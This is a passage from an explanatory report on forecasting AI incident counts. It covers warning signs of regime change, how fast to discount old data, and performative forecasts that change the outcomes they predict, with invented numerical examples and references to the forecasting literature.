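*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied such tests to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models generally did well. Some of the more elaborate models were overconfident, and they failed mainly in particular episodes, such as the financial crisis in the United States and the euro area's inflation surge after the pandemic. A test on the whole period can miss such failures, because forecasts that are too low for a while may be cancelled out by later forecasts that are too high.

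Other signs can appear while the total still looks normal. One is a new source of reports, such as VulnCheck's entry into cataloguing software flaws. Existing organisations can also start to receive more reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a finding that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, so a simpler complaints form could noticeably raise a company's count.

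A new type of incident is another sign that a forecast needs revising, since a trend fitted to the old types contains no information about it. Sidhu and colleagues list finding early indicators of novel failures among the field's open problems. Until someone finds better ones, a forecaster can at least count the incidents that fit no existing category and revise the forecast when, say, three occur in a quarter.

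A shift in who causes harm can also reveal faster growth early. In this invented example, deliberate harm doubles each year while accidents fall by an eighth:

| Year | Accidents | Deliberate harm | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| 2 | 70 | 40 | 110 | 10% |
| 3 | 61 | 80 | 141 | 28% |

At the end of the second year, extending the trend in total incidents would give a forecast of 121 for the third. But the share involving deliberate harm has already risen from 20% to 36%, which is a reason to forecast deliberate and other harm separately.

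A warning sign does not have to replace the old forecast entirely. If a sign is three times as likely in a changed regime as in the old one, the 30% probability becomes

**0.3 × 3 / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) = 56%**

Forecasters should write down the signs and the planned response in advance. Otherwise they may explain away the signs they don't like.

### How fast to discount old data

After a change of regime, old data bias the forecast towards the past. Using only recent data removes this bias, but the estimate is then based on fewer incidents and varies more by chance. The table shows the typical error in the estimated monthly rate for a record that gains an average of 20 incidents a month, assuming they occur independently.

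| What happened | Average of last 24 months | Average of last 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stayed at 20 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| The rate rose to 22 four months ago | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| The rate rose to 30 four months ago | 8.4 | 2.7 |

The longer average is still better after a real increase of 10%, but much worse after an increase of 50%. So the forecaster has to consider how large a change is likely, as well as whether there has been one.

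A forecaster can reduce the weight of each observation a little whenever a new one arrives, instead of dropping old data at a cut-off. *CRPS Learning* (2021), a paper on combining forecasts, notes that the best rate of reduction is usually close to zero. *Online Conditional Vine Copulas* (2026) compared rates in a simulation. Equal weights were best when the data were stable. When the relation between two variables reversed partway through, the best rate was 0.25% per observation. At that rate, an observation loses half its weight after 277 newer ones, which would be 23 years of monthly counts.

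*Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found that 10 to 20 years of monthly data worked best for forecasting inflation, and that 5 years was clearly too few. Most AI incident records have fewer useful years than that, so these figures do not carry over directly, and a forecaster who discounts older years heavily may have almost no data left.

Using only recent data harms more complicated models most. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) simulated a structural break, then used only the last 40 or 20 periods to set the weights for combining several forecasts. Two methods improved, but linear regression got worse because the harm from random error in its estimated weights exceeded the benefit of fresher data.

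The forecaster can also choose the window based on past forecast errors. In the simulations of *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), this raised the error only slightly when the relation was stable and cut it by at least 28% when it was not. Incident records may be too short to compare many windows, but the forecaster can easily publish one forecast from the full record and one from recent months. A large gap between the two is a reason to look for a change of regime.

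### Forecasts that change what they predict

People who read a forecast may act on it and so change the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model stable if it is the best fit for the data that result from using it. For a single published number F, let R(F) be the outcome that follows. A stable point is then a forecast that equals the outcome it causes:

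**F = R(F)**

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. But in the 1950s three economists showed that a stable point exists whenever the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps (surveyed in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

Suppose there would be 1,000 thefts a year involving payment agents if nobody issued a warning, and the developer prevents 0.6 thefts for every theft in the forecast. Then a forecast of F thefts leads to R(F) = 1,000 − 0.6F actual thefts. A forecast of 1,000 leads to 400 thefts, while a forecast of 625 leads to 625. If the forecaster repeats each year's outcome as the next forecast, the forecasts run 1,000, 400, 760, 544, 674 and gradually approach 625.

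Using the last outcome as the next forecast works only if the developer's response to forecasts is weak enough. If there would be 1,000 thefts without prevention, and the developer prevents 1.2 thefts for every theft forecast, a forecast of 1,000 leads to none, a forecast of none leads to 1,000, and the cycle never ends. If the first forecast is 1,000 and each later one is the average of all past outcomes, the later forecasts are 0, 500, 467, 460 and so on, approaching a stable point of about 455. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods converges to stability in this way. Discounting old data too fast can therefore create swings that the forecaster mistakes for changes of regime.

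An inaccurate forecast can be more useful than an accurate one. In the first example, the accurate forecast of 625 thefts leads to 225 more thefts than the inaccurate forecast of 1,000. Deliberate exaggeration would probably stop working once the developer noticed it and began to discount the warnings. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even when the predictions influence those outcomes, but that these predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

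Sometimes no single forecast can be correct. Suppose the developer blocks all large payments if the forecast exceeds 500 thefts, and the block cuts thefts from 1,000 to 100. A forecast above 500 then leads to 100 thefts, and a forecast of 500 or fewer leads to 1,000. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) analyses a similar case, in which a forecast of many Covid-19 infections leads to social distancing. Its solution is to make the forecast conditional on the response. Here, that means forecasting 1,000 thefts without the block and 100 with it. Both forecasts can be correct, whichever response the developer chooses.

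This solution requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the block. Press coverage of the forecast could break this condition by changing how many thefts people report. Abraham and colleagues describe how an AI Incident Database blog post about deepfake fraud led four days later to a *Guardian* article whose headline called the post a study. Similar coverage of a forecast of recorded thefts could raise that number even if the number of actual thefts stayed the same.

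Judging a conditional forecast is difficult because only one of its cases happens. If the developer imposes the block and 100 thefts follow, the forecast for the block was right, but nobody learns whether there would have been 1,000 without it. A scorer who compares the 100 thefts with the warning of 1,000 would wrongly call the warning a false alarm. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a score that can compare a warning system with never warning. With ordinary outcome data, however, never warning could look better because the warnings worked.

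Ordinary proper scoring rules can also reward dishonesty when a forecast influences the decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt, a decision-maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the better action a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the worse one. Its result is easier to predict, so the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out.

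The best evidence comes from applying the response in some places and not in others. If the developer blocks large payments in a randomly chosen 90% of markets, the remaining 10% show what happens without the block. The scorer can give each unblocked market a weight of 10 and each blocked market a weight of 1.11, so that the forecasts with and without the block count equally. If leaving some markets unprotected is unacceptable, the scorer can check forecasts for the next week or two, before the developer has had time to respond. These checks test the forecast of thefts without the block, but only over a period in which fraudsters have also had little time to adapt.
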